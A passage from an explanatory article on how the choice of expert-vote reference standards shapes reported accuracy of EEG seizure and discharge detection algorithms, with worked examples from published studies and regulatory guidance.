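| Majority without the reader being scored | 3 to 8 | 60% | 98.7% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Majority of three readers, with the other two scored | 4 to 18 | 50% | 98.4% | 71.4% | 93.9% |
| Only EEGs on which at least 80% of readers agreed | 2 | Not reported | Not reported | 100% | 95.2% |

The number of positive EEGs ranged from 4 to 18 depending on which three readers voted, although the recordings and the algorithm's output stayed the same. The most lenient and the strictest reader probably account for much of this range. A trio that includes the lenient reader usually needs only one more "yes" for a majority, while a trio that includes the strict reader normally needs a "yes" from both of the others.

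Under every scheme that compared them, the algorithm was more sensitive but less specific than the typical reader, partly because it used a looser criterion. The researchers counted an EEG as flagged if seizures filled 90% of any five-minute window, or four and a half minutes, whereas the definition requires ten minutes.

The algorithm flagged 43 EEGs, and the full majority agreed with seven. The researchers argue that most of the other 36 were not really false alarms, because 17 showed periodic or rhythmic patterns, three showed short seizures, 13 showed significant slowing and only two showed no abnormality. The argument is reasonable for the seizures and the periodic or rhythmic patterns, but slowing is much less specific. If slowing justified an alarm, a large share of very ill patients would trigger one.

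The comparison with readers uses very few cases. A sensitivity of 87.5% means seven out of eight, which is compatible with a true value from about 47% to nearly 100%. The researchers report *p*-values below 0.001 for the three-reader scheme, based on 5,000 resamples. But five readers can form only ten groups of three, and all ten groups judged the same few difficult EEGs, so these *p*-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

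Ceribell staff, including the chief technology officer, were among the authors, and the company owns the readers' reviews. The EEGs were anonymous, so the researchers could not learn the patients' outcomes. They acknowledge that they tested agreement with a majority, not with the truth. The finding that the reference standard is unstable does not depend on the algorithm, and is more secure than the finding that the algorithm is more sensitive than experts.

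### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose experts are unanimous on half of the segments in a test and split 60 to 40 on the other half. For each segment, we draw one expert at random and check whether a model gave the same label. The best strategy for the model is to choose the more popular label every time. It will then match the expert on all of the unanimous segments and on 60% of the others:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80.

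If a model is scored against the label of one randomly drawn expert, the highest accuracy it can expect is the average, over all segments, of the share of experts who chose the most common label. If that average is 80%, more training data cannot raise the limit, because the remaining 20% depends on which expert is drawn.

Experts score lower than this against one another. On a segment where experts split 60 to 40, two randomly drawn experts agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, so they agree 76% of the time over the whole test. The table shows the results when a majority vote replaces the single expert, assuming the votes are independent.

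| Reference standard | Best possible model | Average expert outside the panel |
|---|---|---|
| One random expert | 80% | 76% |
| Majority of 3 | 82% | 76% |
| Majority of 9 | 87% | 77% |
| Majority of 25 | 92% | 78% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 80% |

The model's lead over the average expert grows from 4 percentage points to 20, although neither the model nor the experts have changed. A claim that a model outperforms experts therefore means little unless we know how many people voted on the reference labels.

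Researchers have sometimes mistaken the rate at which human readers agree for the highest accuracy a model can reach. Models had reached about 86% accuracy on a collection of EEGs from Temple University Hospital labelled "normal" or "abnormal". An earlier paper suggested that this was close to the limit, because two neurologists agree on such labels only 86% to 88% of the time. *Scope and Arbitration in Machine Learning Clinical EEG Classification*, by Zhu, Canham and Western, then reported an accuracy of 93.3%. They trained a network on longer stretches of each recording, up to ten minutes, and used a second model to combine its outputs.

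Their explanation is that a model can learn to imitate the team that labelled the collection. The 80% ceiling in the example applies to a randomly drawn expert. If the same team labels the training and test data, the only limit is how consistently that team applies its own standards.

The supposed limit was also too low. If two readers agree 87% of the time and every EEG divides experts in the same proportions, 93% of experts must choose the more popular label, so the ceiling is 93%. If all the disagreement comes from EEGs that divide experts evenly, the ceiling is 87%. The true ceiling lies between these extremes, and a score of 93.3% is barely above the upper one. With only 276 recordings in the test set, chance alone could explain the difference.

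### How a model can beat its own labellers

When the reference standard is the majority vote of a very large panel, a model that always picks the more popular label scores 100% and the average expert scores 80%, even if the model was trained only on those experts' votes. The experts' individual disagreements with the majority largely cancel out in the training data, so the model learns the group's typical answer. It can outscore every expert in the group unless one of them always sides with the majority.

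The typical answer may also be closer to the truth, by Condorcet's argument, but scoring it against the majority's votes cannot show whether it is.

In the epilepsy diagnosis study, most judgments contradicted the established diagnosis in 11 of the 50 cases. A model that always matched the majority would score 100% against the votes and 78% against the diagnoses. An expert who diagnosed 45 of the 50 patients correctly, including six of the 11 that most colleagues got wrong, would score 88% against the votes and 90% against the diagnoses. The choice of reference standard therefore determines whether the model or the expert scores 12 points higher.

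### Scoring against a divided panel

An expert has an unfair advantage when scored against a majority that includes their own vote. On a segment that divides experts 60 to 40, a member of a three-person panel matches the panel's majority 76% of the time, while an outsider matches it only 53% of the time. Leave-one-out consensus removes this advantage by scoring each expert against the majority of the others, as Jing and colleagues did when they compared SPaRCNet with 20 experts.

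In the status epilepticus study, a majority of the whole panel labelled eight EEGs positive, and one reader detected six of them. Three of the eight majorities depended on that reader's own "yes". Without the reader's votes, five EEGs still had a positive majority, and the reader had detected three of them.

This example also shows a weakness of the method: the reference standard changes with each reader left out. With one of five readers left out, a majority requires three out of four votes instead of three out of five. Borderline cases then stop counting as positive, which makes the test easier for the algorithm. Leaving out one expert also does not remove a model's advantage if it trained on votes from the same panel. SPaRCNet was trained on votes from the 20 experts it was compared with, so it matched their habits better than a newly recruited neurologist would.

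Researchers can score a model without a majority label by comparing it with each expert in turn. They then check whether the model agrees with the experts at least as often as the experts agree with one another. In the example with the ceiling of 80%, the ideal model would pass, because it would average 80% agreement with the experts, who would average 76% with one another.

This comparison treats the experts equally and doesn't require deciding who is right. But a model gets the highest score by always giving the most popular answer. Percent agreement is also misleading when the condition is rare. An algorithm that never flagged anything would agree with the strictest reader in the status epilepticus study on 603 of 604 EEGs.

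Scoring a model against the share of expert votes avoids the sudden change in the majority label when the count goes from two votes out of five to three. If three of five readers find status epilepticus in an EEG, an algorithm that flags it gets 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive. If a model gives probabilities, researchers can measure the KL divergence between those probabilities and the vote shares, or check the model's calibration against the votes.

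With a rare condition, however, a single lenient reader can dominate the vote shares. In the status epilepticus study, the most lenient reader found the condition in about 83 EEGs where the majority did not. Since each vote counts as a seventh or a fifth of a positive case, that reader alone would add the equivalent of 12 to 17 positive cases, more than the eight the majority recognised.

Another option is to report results separately for recordings with different levels of agreement. The next table does this for the same algorithm, using the published counts.

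| Readers' verdict on status epilepticus | EEGs | Flagged by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% say "yes" | 2 | 2 |
| Divided, with a majority for "yes" | 6 | 5 |
| Divided, with a majority for "no" | 16 | 8 |
| At least 80% say "no" | 580 | 28 (5%) |

The algorithm flagged half of the disputed EEGs that counted as negative, compared with 5% of the clear negatives. The overall specificity of 93.9% does not show this difference. Eight of the 36 false alarms were on disputed EEGs, and a slightly different panel might have counted some of them as correct. The other 28 were on clear negatives, so they are harder to attribute to disagreement among the readers.

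I find this the most informative of these schemes because readers can see how much of the result depends on disputed cases. But it splits a small test set into even smaller groups, such as the two clear positives. It also gives several figures instead of one, which makes models harder to rank.

### Leaving out the disputed cases

Many researchers remove recordings on which experts disagree. In the status epilepticus study, this would remove only 22 of the 604 EEGs, but those 22 include six of the eight positives. The algorithm's sensitivity would rise from 87.5% to 100% and its specificity from 93.9% to 95.2%.

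A test of SpikeNet2, a model that detects epileptiform discharges, shows how exclusions can affect a comparison with experts. In *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales*, Li, Goldenholz and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model could recognise EEGs that contain at least one discharge. One of their test sets had 100 EEGs, each with votes from up to 14 experts. They counted an EEG as positive if at least 75% of the experts had said "yes", and as negative if none had. They excluded the other 35 EEGs, which left 25 positive and 40 negative.

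SpikeNet2 separated these two groups almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.995. But a single "yes" was enough to exclude an otherwise negative EEG, so all 14 experts had answered "no" for every negative that remained. If a model is right on 97% of the 65 clear EEGs and 70% of the 35 disputed ones, its accuracy on all 100 is about 88%. A clinic cannot remove the difficult EEGs in advance, and doctors need the most help with those.

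The rule makes the experts look better too. The experts in the comparison were probably the ones who had voted. If so, none of them could have a false positive, because an EEG with even one "yes" vote did not count as negative. Li and colleagues report that 32% of the experts did better than SpikeNet2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 79%, so the test does not show whether the model was better or worse than most experts. They also tried other cut-offs for positive and negative EEGs in a supplement.

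The choice of negative examples can even change which model looks best. The table compares SpikeNet2 with its predecessor, SpikeNet1, at recognising single discharges.

| Area under the ROC curve | SpikeNet1 | SpikeNet2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test set from Boston hospitals | 0.760 | 0.973 |
| External test set | 0.979 | 0.942 |

In the external set, the positive examples were waves that at least two of three experts had marked, and the negatives were random stretches that nobody had marked. Most random stretches of EEG look nothing like a discharge. SpikeNet2's main improvement was training on 52,836 harmless waves that an earlier version had mistaken for discharges. A test with few such lookalikes would show little benefit from that training. The Boston test may have favoured SpikeNet2, since the model's training data came from the same hospitals.

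Researchers can reasonably exclude disputed cases if they want to check that a model gets the obvious ones right. They should then report how many cases they removed and the model's output for those cases.

### Outside evidence

None of these methods can reveal a mistake that most experts share. Finding one requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a video and EEG recording of one of the patient's usual attacks.

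Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*, used both kinds of reference standard. Their model, SCORE-AI, sorts routine EEGs into one normal and four abnormal categories. The team trained it on 30,493 recordings annotated by 17 experts. They then compared it with 11 experts on 100 EEGs from several centres and with 14 experts on 9,785 EEGs from one centre. A third test set contained 60 EEGs from patients whose attacks had been recorded on video and EEG.

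NeurologyLive reports the following results for detecting epileptiform activity on those 60 EEGs. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 patients with epilepsy and 30 without.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE-AI | 86.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Majority of three experts | 93.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |

The two differed in accuracy by three EEGs, so they were about equally good. More importantly, the majority vote of three experts was wrong about ten of the 60 patients, and eight of those errors were false alarms.

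Judged against the outside evidence, SCORE-AI was slightly more accurate than the experts' majority. It made four errors among the patients with epilepsy and three among the others, while the majority made two and eight. If the majority had been the reference standard instead, the experts would have scored 100% by definition, and SCORE-AI would have scored between 72% and 88%. The range is wide because the two gave different answers for between 7 and 17 patients, depending on how many of their errors were on the same patients.

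Outside evidence usually establishes whether a patient has epilepsy, not whether a particular wave is a discharge. As Li and colleagues point out, discharges do not prove that someone has epilepsy, and their absence does not rule it out. A reader scored against the diagnosis would be marked wrong for correctly seeing nothing unusual in the EEG of a patient with epilepsy. Patients whose attacks have been recorded may also differ from other patients who have an EEG, because the recording usually requires a hospital stay and attacks frequent enough to capture.

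Doctors often consider how a patient responds to treatment when diagnosing status epilepticus, but a patient may improve or fail to improve for other reasons. It would still have been useful to know how the patients with disputed EEGs fared.

If no outside evidence exists, experts can at least have more information when they set the reference standard. Janmohamed, Nhu and colleagues (2022), in *Moving the field forward*, propose three levels of reliability for labels of epileptiform discharges:

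1. Experts know the patient's history and scans, and can compare the wave with a longer recording that ideally includes seizures.
2. A few trained readers require four or five of the six standard criteria.
3. Experts rely on experience alone, without context.

One suggestion is to train on cheaper labels and save the more rigorous ones for the test. This seems sensible because random errors in the training labels partly average out, while errors in the test labels directly distort the score.

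The evidence for ranking the second level above the third is weak. Janmohamed and colleagues cite the study by Kural and colleagues, in which the criteria were 88% to 91% accurate and the experts who used no criteria were 92% accurate. In the later experiment with 200 waves, applying the criteria did not improve agreement either.

The status epilepticus researchers withheld clinical information because they thought it unfair to give it to readers and not to the algorithm. This is a good reason to withhold it from the readers being compared with the algorithm, but not from the people who set the reference standard, who should have as much information as possible. In the 60-patient test of SCORE-AI, these roles were separate because the correct answer came from the recorded attacks, not from the experts being compared with the model.

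### What regulators ask for

Janmohamed and colleagues state that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires three EEG readers to label the data before it approves an algorithm. Recent clearances follow this pattern. In April 2025, the FDA cleared Ceribell's seizure detection software after a test on recordings from 1,701 patients (FDA, 2025). The test counted an event as a seizure if two of three expert neurologists, who did not see the software's output, agreed on it.

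The FDA (2025) cleared a version for infants in November. Innolitics (2025), a company that summarises such clearances, reports that the infant version's reference standard was also agreement between at least two of three neurologists. The makers of autoSCORE, which reads EEGs, tested it on 80 recordings against a consensus of three experts, according to Innolitics' *autoSCORE (V 2.0.0)*.

However, three readers seem to be a convention and not a written rule. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA asks companies how many clinicians took part and what their qualifications were, but does not set a minimum. It defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about a patient or recording, and asks companies to describe:

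- how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is
- what they did with equivocal or missing answers
- what information the clinicians had, how they graded the cases and how the company combined their answers
- how much clinicians differed from one another or from themselves, and whether this is within commonly accepted limits

The guidance also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions. It covers most of the problems described above but lets the company choose the solutions, so a company could exclude every disputed recording as long as it said so. The "commonly accepted" limits are also unclear for EEG, where published kappas for seizures range from 0.34 to above 0.9.

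These are recommendations, and the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. That month, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the FDA had made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Developers are also expected to manage how they annotate and label the data. A label that contradicts a recorded attack is clearly an error, but when competent experts split 60 to 40 over a segment, neither label is plainly wrong. Replacing their votes with a majority label would make the data look cleaner without making them more accurate.

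Ceribell's public clearance summary compares its software with the majority opinion of three neurologists, but does not state how often they disagreed or how the software's results would have changed with three others. The software had to detect at least 70% of the episodes that the majority recognised, with no more than 0.446 false alarms an hour, or about 11 a day. Both limits applied to the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval. The software passed comfortably, detecting 94% to 97% of episodes at the three levels of seizure activity tested. The summary reports this figure as "positive percent agreement", a term that statisticians prefer to "sensitivity" when the comparison is with other readers' opinions rather than an established truth.

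Measuring how much a result depends on the choice of readers need not be expensive. A company that recruited five readers instead of three could calculate the result for each of the ten possible trios and publish the range. The status epilepticus study used this method and found that the same 604 EEGs could contain 4 or 18 positive cases, depending on the trio.
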